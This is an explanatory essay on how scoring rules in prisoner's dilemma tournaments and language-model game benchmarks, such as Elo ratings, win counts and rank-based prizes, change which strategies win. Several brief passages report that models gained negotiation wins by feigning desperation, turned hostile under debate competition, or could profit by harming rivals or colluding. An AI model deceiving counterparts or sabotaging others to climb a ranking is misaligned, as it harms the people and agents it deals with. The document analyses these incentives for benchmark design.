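Total-points scoring depends on how large the payoffs are relative to one another, a weakness that match-win scoring avoids. Rapoport and colleagues point to experiments with seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma, published by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah in 1965. Cooperation ranged from 26.8 percent to 77.4 percent, depending on the payoffs. It was lowest in a game that paid 50 points for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −50 for being exploited.

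The 2015 paper suggests that tit for tat might not have won Axelrod's tournament if the two extreme payoffs had been 200 and −200. The paper doesn't test this, but the four-program tournament shows how it could happen. The table gives total points when each match lasts 200 rounds, as in Axelrod's first tournament.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Each reciprocator | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1,399 | 612 |
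| 50, 1, −1, −50 | 151 | −447 |
| 200, 1, −1, −200 | 1 | 3 |

The defector wins in the last row. It gains 200 points in the first round of each match and loses 1 point in each of the remaining 199, for a total of 1 point per match. A reciprocator loses 399 points to the defector and earns 400 from its two cooperative matches. All three sets of payoffs are valid prisoner's dilemmas, and the programs play identically in each. Kretz, whose 2011 simulations Rapoport and colleagues cite, also found that different strategies won under different payoffs.

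The defector wins three matches in every row of the table, and the others win none. A ranking by wins therefore stays the same when the payoffs change, but only because it leaves out how much each player earned.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Most benchmarks don't publish a simple count of wins, because beating a strong opponent is better evidence of strength than beating a weak one, and models don't always play the same opponents. They publish a rating instead. The best-known system, Elo, takes its name from Arpad Elo, who developed it for chess. It predicts player A's score against player B from the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

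expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 400 points above their opponent has an expected score of 0.91.

After a game, the system compares the prediction with the result. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo give the update as follows:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

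K sets how far one game can move a rating. If K is 32 and the players start with equal ratings, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and the loser drops 16. Predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 to everyone's rating would not change them.

Neither formula uses the payoffs. Over 200 rounds, always defect beats always cooperate by 1,000 points to 0 and tit for tat by 204 to 199. Against equally rated opponents, both wins raise its rating by the same amount. If every program in the four-program tournament starts at 1,000 and the defector plays its matches first, its rating rises to about 1,046, while each reciprocator's falls to about 985. The draws between the reciprocators then barely change the ratings.

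Elo updates ratings one game at a time, so the order of the games can affect the result. Language models with fixed weights don't improve between matches, so many benchmarks analyze all the games together using the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians introduced in 1952. It gives each player i a positive strength γ_i and assumes that

chance that i beats j = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the actual results most likely. Converting each strength γ to 400 × log₁₀(γ) puts it on the Elo scale, and the two formulas give the same predictions.

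This search fails for a player that wins every match. In the four-program tournament, the reciprocators draw with one another, so each can have a strength of 1. The table shows how likely the defector's three wins would be at different strengths.

| Defector's strength | Rating lead over each reciprocator | Chance of winning all three matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 382 | 72.9% |
| 99 | 798 | 97.0% |
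| 999 | 1,200 | 99.7% |

One program came last on points, yet a higher strength always fits its results better, so its rating has no upper limit.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kaggle's Game Arena now schedules and rates its matches. The scheduler, which chooses which models should meet next, subtracts a penalty for extreme strengths so that even a perfect record gives a finite estimate. With the scheduler's default settings, the defector in the four-program tournament would be 181 points ahead of each reciprocator. If everyone played each match ten times with the same results, the defector's lead would grow to 460 points. The size of an undefeated player's lead therefore depends on the penalty and the number of matches, as well as on how it plays.

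### How current benchmarks compute their ratings

Game Arena's pilot used a different measure for each game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated models with Bradley–Terry in chess and by chips won in poker. For Werewolf, they estimated each model's contribution in each role separately, because the role a player receives affects its chance of winning.

Kaggle's newer leaderboard combines ten games into one rating. Plomecka and colleagues reduce each of 147,015 matches among 39 models to a win, a draw or a loss, then fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all of them. They weight the results so that each game counts equally, however many matches it has. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361. The 63-point gap means that Carbon has an expected score of about 0.59 against Argon.

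This method avoids having to decide how many poker chips equal a win at chess, but it also discards the size of each victory, which can matter a great deal in poker. In the pilot, Grok 4 ranked third out of ten models, winning an average of 27.1 big blinds (the larger of poker's two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. But it won more than half of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high total to large margins in favorable pairings. Grok 4 won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini, for example.

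GPT-5 mini acted much like Axelrod's kingmakers. It lost an average of 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, which added about 10.5 to a typical opponent's overall average. Grok 4 led fourth-placed Claude Opus 4.5 by only 9.5. A model especially good at taking chips from GPT-5 mini could therefore overtake one that was better against everyone else.

Both measures are reasonable for two-player poker, which is zero-sum and so has no cooperation that a ranking could leave out. Chips won measure how much a model can take from this set of opponents, including the weak ones, and match wins measure how reliably it finishes ahead. But the instructions models receive should fit the measure used to rank them. In Game Arena's poker task, models are told to maximize their expected chips, while the combined leaderboard counts only which model finished each 100-hand match ahead.

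Reducing results to wins is more questionable in Bargaining, the only one of the ten games that Plomecka and colleagues classify as not zero-sum at all. Two models, each with private values for the items, divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs. If they reach a deal, each scores the value of what it receives. Otherwise, both score zero.

The paper doesn't specify how these two scores determine a win. The simplest rule would give the win to the higher score. Suppose a model can accept a deal worth 6 points to itself and 8 to its opponent. If models are ranked by points, accepting is clearly better than getting nothing. Under the win rule, accepting would be a loss, while no deal would be a 0–0 draw. A model that refused the deal would rank higher than one that accepted it, even though refusing leaves both sides worse off. Because the values are private, a model couldn't always tell which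 deals to refuse, but stubbornness would hurt its ranking less than it does when models are ranked by points.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 and found that acting aggressively or pretending to be desperate could substantially raise a model's win rate against another model. Those models are long out of date, and a higher win rate doesn't by itself show that a model earned more across all its negotiations, including any that ended without a deal.

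Some other changes in method have little effect on Kaggle's leaderboard. Plomecka and colleagues recalculated it in six alternative ways, such as averaging each model's rank across the games. Each reversed the order of only 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models. But all six methods start from the same wins, draws and losses, so they can't show what would happen if the leaderboard used payoffs.

In another benchmark, *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bidding, bluffing and bargaining, the two measures disagree. It rates agents with TrueSkill, which extends the idea behind Elo to games with more than two players. TrackerAgent, which is not a language model, won 53.6 percent of its games, with a median score of 3,550. The model listed as G3.1-FL won 44.9 percent, with a median of 3,930. TrueSkill placed TrackerAgent higher because it counts how often an agent finishes ahead, not by how much. The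 difference in rating was well within the margin of error, so the example illustrates the rule but is weak evidence that either agent is better. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which reports a competition for language-model agents, also tracks them with TrueSkill.

*SocialGym* partly separates cooperation from competition by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its 18 competitive games and scoring its cooperative games by win rate. It also rates models on each type of game, and these ratings can differ sharply from the overall one. In the matrix games, Gemma3-4B came second while the larger Gemma3-12B came last, 166 points behind. The overall rating mostly reflects the games with hidden roles, so readers can learn little from it about how models behave in a prisoner's dilemma.

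### Why prizes for the top places favor risky play

Even total-points scoring can encourage a poor strategy if only the top places win prizes. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld compares two entries. One reliably scores 90 points and finishes somewhere between 10th and 20th. The other has a 10 percent chance of scoring 100 and coming first, and a 90 percent chance of scoring zero and coming last. If only the top three win prizes, the second entry is the better one to submit, even though its average score is only 10.

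The same incentive can favor defection when an entrant doesn't know its opponents' strategies. Suppose 20 programs enter a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 200-round matches and a single prize. An entrant believes there is a 10 percent chance that the other 19 all always cooperate and a 90 percent chance that they all play tit for tat.

| Entrant's choice | Average points per match | Chance of the prize |
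|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 600 | 5% |
| Always defect | 284 | 10% |

If the entrant plays tit for tat, all 20 programs cooperate and tie, so it has a one in 20 chance of the prize. If it always defects, it comes last against the reciprocators but wins outright against the unconditional cooperators. Compared with tit for tat, always defecting cuts the entrant's expected points by more than half but doubles its chance of the prize.

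Top-heavy prizes favor whichever disposition has the better chance of an exceptional result. This isn't always the more aggressive one, because always defect earns a predictably low score against opponents that are certain to retaliate. But an entrant that is already comfortably ahead can protect its place by playing safely, and Oesterheld notes that forecasters in contests sometimes have a reason to make their scores less variable.

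Match-win scoring creates a similar incentive within a single match. A poker agent loses the match whether it finishes 10 chips behind or 1,000, so an agent that is behind with a few hands left may do best to make a large bet that loses chips on average but offers some chance of catching up.

Contest rules can add to the effect. The IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* (2026) describes a contest that offered $6,000 in prizes for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, and ranked each account by its best agent. Entrants with several agents aren't penalized if one does badly, so they have a reason to try risky variants and let the luckiest one count.

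The most principled alternative, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation article, is to pay entrants in proportion to the points they earn. An entry averaging 90 points would then earn nine times as much as one averaging 10, and gambling for first place would bring no advantage. But this scheme pays people just for entering, and organizers can't divide attention and prestige in proportion to points. Publishing full scores helps a little, because readers can see when second place was almost as good as first. Besides encouraging risk-taking, prizes based on rank can give entrants a reason to harm their rivals.

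### When to count wins and when to count points

Rapoport and colleagues call total points an odd way to choose a winner, noting that nobody ranks soccer teams by the goals they score in a season or chess players by the pieces they capture. But goals and captured pieces are only means of winning a match, whereas the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are supposed to represent everything the player wants. A player that prefers a 14–9 win to a 30–30 draw is therefore playing a different game rather than playing the prisoner's dilemma better.

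Axelrod's rules told entrants to maximize their total points, but Rapoport and colleagues judge from the program descriptions that most entries aimed to win individual matches. So the tournament's ranking may partly reflect which entrants followed the instructions. The same problem could arise with language models, whose training data contains far more games that people play to win than games in which a high-scoring draw is a good result.

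Wins are the right measure when finishing ahead is the whole aim, as in chess or a contest for a single contract. They are also useful when the payoffs are in arbitrary units, or when a few huge payoffs would outweigh all the others. In a zero-sum game, counting wins doesn't hide any cooperation, because the players can't make a joint gain.

Points are the better measure in a mixed-motive game, where how much the players earn together matters as well as who earns more. In GovSim's fishing game, for example, five models with equal catches are tied whether they empty the lake in the first month or keep fishing for a year. Only the size of the catch distinguishes the two outcomes. But the designer must be able to defend the payoffs, because changing them can change a ranking by points.

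A designer can combine results from different games without switching to wins by first rescaling the payoffs in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, 0 could stand for the 1 point a round that two defectors each get, and 1 for the 3 points that two cooperators each get. The reciprocators in the four-program tournament averaged 2.3 points a round, which becomes 0.65, and the defector averaged 1.4, which becomes 0.2. This keeps the benefit of cooperation in the score. Choosing the two reference points still takes judgment, and there may be no natural choice in a game such as poker, which has no cooperative outcome.

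## When harming a rival improves one's rank

Even a benchmark that counts points usually publishes them as a ranking, and a player can climb a ranking either by earning more or by making its rivals earn less. In the Cooperative AI Foundation article, Oesterheld imagines a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which a player occasionally gets the chance to remove 100 points from its opponent's score without changing its own. The opponent can't detect this, so it can't retaliate. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do it, but a player that cares about its rank always does, because the loss may drop the opponent below it.

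Suppose 24 programs each play a 200-round match against every other program, cooperate in every round, and earn 600 points per match. Suppose also that once per match, each program can lower its opponent's score by 100 points without changing its own. If no program does this, all 24 tie at 23 × 600 = 13,800 points. If one program does it in every match, it still has 13,800 points but each of the others has 13,700, so it wins outright. If all 24 do it in every match, they tie again with only 11,500 points each.

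Harming another player is spite when it leaves one's own payoff unchanged or lowers it, even if there is no ill will. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) uses the word more narrowly, for an agent that wants to frustrate others as an end in itself. The winning program above needs no such motive, because the ranking alone makes the harm worthwhile.

### How much a harmful act is worth

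Suppose there are N players, and a player's standing is its own total minus the average total of the others. The player can pay c points to take h points from one rival. Its own total falls by c, and the others' average falls by h/(N − 1), because only one of them loses anything. Its standing therefore changes by

h/(N − 1) − c

and it improves when

h > c(N − 1)

The condition is the same if the average includes the player itself. It is also the same if the player harms every opponent once, because it then loses (N − 1)c and lowers the others' average by h.

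| Players (N) | Harm needed for each point paid | Most a player could pay for a 100-point harm and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 1 point | 100 points |
| 24 | More than 23 points | 4.3 points |
| 39 (as on Kaggle's leaderboard) | More than 38 points | 2.6 points |

Giving up points to harm a rival is much less attractive in a large field, but it can still help a player win when few others are in contention. Suppose two of the 24 programs are far ahead of the rest, and one gives up 60 points to take 100 from the other. It loses ground to the field's average but gains 40 points on the only rival that could beat it. Oesterheld notes that when only two players have a realistic chance of first place, their encounters are effectively zero-sum however many others enter, provided that the two can recognize each other. Hiding the players' identities, as Royale does by giving its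 models letters for names, makes such targeting harder.

Having many rivals does not remove the incentive to harm all of them at once. If an act lowers a model's own score by c points and each rival's score by h points, the rivals' average falls by the full h, so the model gains on that average whenever h is greater than c. A model that floods a shared market or overfishes a shared lake does this kind of damage.

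Oesterheld guesses that the incentive to harm a rival is fairly weak in the plain prisoner's dilemma, which offers few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself. The payoffs support this. Turning a round of mutual cooperation into one of mutual defection lowers each player's score by 2 points. Even the late defections by S&R and T&C in Axelrod's first tournament hurt their own scores more than it appeared. Had these programs defected against tit for tat only in the last round, they and tit for tat would each have scored 2 points more.

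Oesterheld expects more complex games to offer more chances for spite that requires little sacrifice. In a simulated market, for instance, an agent could steer a rival toward a bad supplier with a message that would take almost no effort to write.

Some evidence suggests that competition makes language models more hostile. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that agents under competitive pressure in debates developed socially harmful behaviors, which it calls over-competition. But hostility in a debate doesn't show that a model would give up its own points to hurt a rival.

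### Spite in small populations

The same condition appears in evolutionary theory, because a strategy spreads when it outscores the others in its population. Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone plays it, no rare newcomer can do better. His standard definition assumes an infinite population, where one newcomer has no effect on the average score of the rest.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition of evolutionary stability to finite populations. In such a population, a newcomer that gives up c points to lower the score of one of the N − 1 others by h ends up ahead of their average when h > c(N − 1), just as in a tournament. Schaffer concluded that players of a stable strategy in such populations act spitefully, lowering their competitors' payoffs as well as raising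 their own. This tendency is stronger in smaller populations.

Population size also matters in the hawk–dove game. With a prize V of 2 points and an injury penalty C of 10, a very large population settles at 20 percent hawks. If there are only N players and each meets every other once, hawks and doves score equally when the share of hawks is V/C + 1/N. The extra 1/N arises because a hawk can't fight itself, so it faces one hawk fewer than each dove does.

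| Players | Share of hawks at which both types score equally | Average payoff per player per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 30% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 21% | 0.79 |
| Very many | 20% | 0.80 |

The smallest group has twice the share of hawks and earns the least, although the payoffs are the same in every row. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's definition to small groups such as neighboring countries. They found that players with evolutionarily stable preferences fight rather than accept some peaceful ways of sharing resources that players concerned only with their own payoffs would accept.

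Economists have found a similar effect among firms that copy one another. Vega-Redondo's *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997) models identical firms that each choose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rises. The firms imitate whichever of them made the largest profit and occasionally try something else. In the long run, they produce so much that the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, which economists call the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome.

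A small example shows how imitation leads there. Two firms make the same product at a cost of $1 a unit, and its price in dollars is 13 minus the total number of units they make.

| Firm A's output | Firm B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $5 | $16 | $16 |
| 5 | 4 | $4 | $15 | $12 |
| 5 | 5 | $3 | $10 | $10 |
| 6 | 5 | $2 | $6 | $5 |
| 6 | 6 | $1 | $0 | $0 |

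When each firm makes four units, neither can increase its profit by changing its output if the other's output stays the same. If A makes a fifth unit, it loses $1 and B loses $4. A is now more profitable than B, so B copies it, and both are worse off than before. The same thing happens when A makes a sixth unit.

At six units each, the process stops. A firm that cut back to five would earn $5, but its rival would earn $6, so the firm would copy its rival and return to six, even though cutting back had made it money.

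Extra output lowers the price for every competitor, so adding firms doesn't remove the effect. Customers benefit because the price in the example falls from $5 to $1. Ranking models that run vending machines by relative profit could therefore encourage price wars and discourage cartels, which would be good for buyers even though the models earned less.

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to other games, some of which have no such customers. In common-pool resource games, for example, people draw on a shared stock such as a fishery, where the equivalent of producing too much is catching too much.

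Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that Vega-Redondo's prediction fails in theory if the firms' costs differ even slightly, because every outcome in which they all produce the same amount then occurs some of the time. In the paper's experiments, however, the competitive outcome was still a good predictor of behavior.

### Extortionate strategies

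A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can also stay ahead of an opponent by controlling how they share the benefits of cooperation. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) studied strategies defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They found that certain choices of these probabilities, which they called zero-determinant strategies, force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the opponent does.

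An extortionate strategy, played by X against Y, enforces the line

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

Here s_X and s_Y are the players' average scores per round, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is an extortion factor greater than 1. If χ is 3, X's gain over mutual defection is always three times Y's.

With Axelrod's payoffs, one strategy that enforces a factor of 3 works as follows:

| Previous round | Chance that X cooperates next |
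|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose Y always cooperates. Only the first and third rows then apply, so the share x of rounds in which X cooperates must satisfy

x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x)

This gives x = 7/11. X earns 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, for an average of 3.73. Y earns 3 points or none, for an average of 1.91. Subtracting the 1 point that each would get from mutual defection leaves gains of 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3 to 1. The ratio stays the same against other opponents:

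| Y's strategy | X's average score | Y's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit for tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Y does best by always cooperating, even though X gets most of the benefit. Press and Dyson argue that an opponent that simply adjusts its play to raise its own score will therefore give in. An opponent that thinks X might change its strategy has a reason to resist. It can defect, lowering both players' scores, in the hope that X will settle for less. Tit for tat is the limiting case in which χ equals 1, so both players get the same long-run score.

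#### Extortion in tournaments

An extortioner does well under match-win scoring because, over a long match, its average score never falls below its opponent's. It does much worse on points because it ends up in mutual defection with other extortioners and with reciprocators such as tit for tat. Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported a tournament of 19 strategies that included Extort-2, with an extortion factor of 2, and ZDGTFT-2, a generous strategy that lets its opponent come out ahead. Dyson, commenting in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), pointed out that Extort-2 won many matches but scored few points, while ZDGTFT-2 won few matches but scored many points.

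In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) reproduced that tournament and then ran one with 204 strategies. The table shows five of those strategies.

| Strategy | Rank on points | Average points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
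| ZDGTFT-2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

The leading program's designers had trained it to maximize its score. Knight and colleagues found that it and the other top scorers cooperated with one another but extorted some of the weaker strategies. Extorting only the opponents that gave in earned more points than extorting everyone.

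Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either extortionate or generous opponents. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortioners earned more than generous players when games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. That fits Press and Dyson's argument, since there is little point in punishing a program that won't change.

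*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested what happens when people are paid for finishing ahead. Pairs of students played 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for money. In some pairs, one particular player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 percent more than the other, and in other pairs either player could win it. The bonus was slightly more than the average player in these pairs earned from the whole game.

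| | No bonus | One player could win the bonus | Either player could win the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average earnings per round, without the bonus | €0.23 | €0.19 | €0.19 |

Players who behaved like extortioners beat their partners, but they earned less from the game itself than generous players did in pairs without a bonus, so only the bonus made extortion worthwhile. The effect might be weaker in a larger ranking, because the experiment used pairs, where finishing ahead means beating just one person.

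#### Extortion under evolution

An extortioner's success can also reduce its later earnings, because as more players copy its strategy, it meets more extortioners. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund studied this in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2013), using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. Two cooperators therefore get 2 points each, and two defectors get nothing.

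In one of their examples, extortioners with a factor of 100 compete with players who use win-stay lose-shift. Win-stay lose-shift players average 2 points a round against each other and 0.01 against extortioners. Extortioners average 1.13 against win-stay lose-shift players and 0 against each other. The table compares two populations in which 40 percent of the players use win-stay lose-shift.

| Population | Win-stay lose-shift average | Extortioner average |
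|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Five players | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The order reverses because no player plays against itself. In the group of five, each of the two win-stay lose-shift players faces only one other player of its own kind, while each extortioner exploits two of its four opponents.

When Hilbe and colleagues simulated players who copied higher scorers, extortion prevailed only in very small populations. With their main settings, it no longer did so once there were more than ten players. In larger populations, it could help cooperation spread. Extortioners score about the same as constant defectors when there are few cooperators, so they can become common by chance. Win-stay lose-shift can then replace them, although it struggles to spread among constant defectors.

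In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin found that generous zero-determinant strategies do better in all but the smallest populations. Two generous players cooperate and earn the full reward. If play departs from mutual cooperation, a generous player falls further short of that reward than its opponent does.

A strategy can be only so generous and still resist replacement by any other strategy. When selection pressure is weak, the opponent's shortfall must be at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of the generous player's own. This is 80 percent with three players, 58 percent with ten and 51 percent with 100, so a generous player can bear more of the loss in a larger population. In the researchers' simulations, populations of 100 that started with extortion evolved toward generosity.

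### Separating opponents from rivals

Oesterheld proposes a simple way to remove the incentive for spite. Organizers randomly divide the entrants into groups A and B. Everyone in A plays everyone in B, and nobody plays within their own group. The organizers then rank each group separately by the points its members earned. Taking 100 points from an opponent no longer improves an entrant's rank, because the opponent is in the other ranking. Academic conferences can use the same idea by not assigning reviewers papers that compete with their own, so that reviewers have no competitive reason to mark a paper down.

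The drawback of the split is that each entrant meets fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, each faces 39 opponents in a full round robin but only 20 under an even split. (Oesterheld's article says 19.) If the opponents are a random sample of possible strategies, the sampling error in an entrant's average score rises by about 40 percent. Both this loss of precision and the spite that the split is meant to prevent matter less as the number of entrants grows.

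Games for more than two players would need more groups. A seven-player game such as *Agent Island* would need seven, with one player from each in every match. With 39 models, each ranking would contain only five or six.

Players can also regain the incentive to harm their opponents if they expect outsiders to combine the two rankings and declare the highest scorer overall the real winner. With few entrants, this comparison is unreliable because the two groups faced different opponents, but it becomes fairer as the groups grow.

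Organizers could publish only how far each entrant finished behind the leader of its group. Oesterheld points out that outsiders might still combine the two groups' rankings if both groups contained a similar program, such as one that always defects. Publishing ranks without scores would prevent this, but it would also hide close results and make gambling for first place more attractive. If the strategies are public, or are language models that anyone can pay to use, anyone can run a full round robin and publish their own ranking.

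A permanent split could cause a different problem in an evolutionary tournament. If organizers copied the winners within each group, extortioners in group A would never play one another, so spreading would no longer lower their scores in that way. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated two separate populations that played only against each other. When both adapted at the same speed, they moved toward constant defection. When one adapted 200 times faster, the slower population came to extort the faster one and gained more than ten times as much. Organizers who repeat a split tournament over many generations could reduce this risk by mixing all the players and drawing new groups each generation.

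## Choosing the opponents

Dividing entrants into groups changes which opponents each one meets, and this can reverse a ranking even if the payoffs and the scoring rule stay the same. In the four-program tournament, always defect came last on total points, with 42 to each reciprocator's 69. The table shows what each program would earn in each ten-round match if always cooperate replaced one of the two tit for tat programs. Scores against a program's own copy are in brackets.

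| Program | Against tit for tat | Against grim trigger | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Total without own copy | Total with own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | (30) | 30 | 30 | 9 | 69 | 99 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | (30) | 30 | 9 | 69 | 99 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | (30) | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| Always defect | 14 | 14 | 50 | (10) | 78 | 88 |

When strategies don't play copies of themselves, always defect now leads with 78 points, because it earns 50 against always cooperate, compared with only 14 against the second tit for tat earlier. The two remaining reciprocators still have 69 each, since always cooperate plays against them exactly as tit for tat did. Always cooperate finishes last, but its presence determines which strategy wins, much like that of the kingmakers in Axelrod's first tournament.

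Adding a match between each program and its own copy reverses the order again. Without these matches, the four programs face different opponents, and always defect is the only one that never meets a defector. Always defect earns only 10 points against its own copy, while each of the others earns 30, so it drops from first to last.

Even when every program meets the same field, a program's rank depends on which opponents are in that field. Compared with tit for tat, always defect earns 20 points more against each unconditional cooperator, 16 fewer against each reciprocator and 1 more against each defector. In the example, these differences add up to 20 − 32 + 1 = −11, so always defect scores 88 and tit for tat scores 99. Always defect outscores tit for tat once the field has more than about four unconditional cooperators for every five reciprocators. In 200-round matches, it gains 400 points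 against each unconditional cooperator and loses 396 against each reciprocator, so it needs roughly equal numbers of the two.

### Axelrod's second tournament with new opponents

The same question applies to Axelrod's tournaments, which produced the most famous result in the field. The code for the first tournament is lost, but the programs from the second survive in Fortran, an old programming language. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reports getting them to run on modern computers with minimal changes, then running the whole tournament 25,000 times because some of the programs make random choices.

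Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen that came third in the original tournament won about 31 percent. Axelrod held it only once, so if the reconstruction is accurate, there was more than a one-in-three chance that another program would have won. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit for tat, but it can break out of a run of mutual retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its opponent seems random or mostly hostile, and defects if so.

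Most programs finished within three places of their original rank. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to 12th. The researchers found and corrected a bug in its code but can't tell whether it affected the 1980 result. Tit for tat also came first when they left out matches between a program and its own copy, which matter much less among 63 programs than among four.

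The original field suited tit for tat. Entrants knew it had won the first tournament, and many designed programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, programs cooperated in 75 percent of their moves. The field was also less varied than its size suggests. A program's scores against five of the others accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in overall scores.

The researchers added newer strategies from the Axelrod-Python library to test how much the result depended on this field. They ran a tournament for every combination of one to four of the 209 new strategies, nearly 79 million tournaments in total.

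| Newcomers added to the original 63 | Share of tournaments won by tit for tat | Share won by Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

The paper doesn't explain why tit for tat's share falls and then rises. The original programs still made up at least 94 percent of every field, so these results show how hard it is for a few newcomers to change the outcome, not whether tit for tat would do well in a field of different programs.

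Larger changes did unseat it. When the researchers added all the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, the generous ZDGTFT-2 came first, Borufsen's program second and tit for tat fourth. When they combined the original programs with all 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's was the highest-ranked original, in 16th place. Most of the strategies above it had been trained automatically. Like the top scorers in the 204-strategy tournament, they exploited weaker opponents, which were more numerous in the larger field.

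Random errors also changed the rankings. When each move had a 1 percent chance of being switched to its opposite, cooperation among the original 63 programs fell from 75 to 65 percent. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit for tat, and the new winner cooperated less than the average program. In the field of 272, the best original program came fifth with a 1 percent error rate and third with a 5 percent rate. Some of the more complicated entries from 1980 may therefore have been better than their ranks suggested. The researchers add that the test is a little unfair, since entrants would probably have prepared for errors if the rules had included them.

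In a blog post about *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Vincent Knight writes, "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake." *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), a broader study, evaluated 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments. In a 2025 summary of this research, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology reports that strategies that excelled under Axelrod's conditions often failed against a wider variety of opponents.

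One remedy is to test strategies in more than one field of opponents. *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions* (Li, Hingston and Kendall) proposes running a series of competitions with randomly chosen participants and judging each strategy on its results across all of them. This shows whether a strategy wins in most fields or only in a few. But the designer still has to choose the pool the participants are drawn from, and if most strategies in that pool resemble tit for tat, most of the randomly chosen participants will too.

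### Entries that help one another

A field can also include entries that work as a team. In 2004, researchers could submit more than one program each to a contest marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain how their group at the University of Southampton won. The group entered four teams of 28 programs, or 112 of the 223 entries.

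The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began every match with a fixed sequence that served as a password. When an ordinary team member recognized its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and always defected against outsiders. In a 200-round match, a leader could therefore get almost 1,000 points from a member, compared with 600 from steady mutual cooperation, while an outsider playing tit for tat would get only about 200.

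The rival entrants Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list the scores from the league without random errors. Southampton's programs took the top three places, and the winner scored 117,057 points. The best program from outside the team, grim trigger, scored 100,611, so the winner had 16 percent more. (Rogers and colleagues give the margin as 13 percent, perhaps because they are describing the league with errors.)

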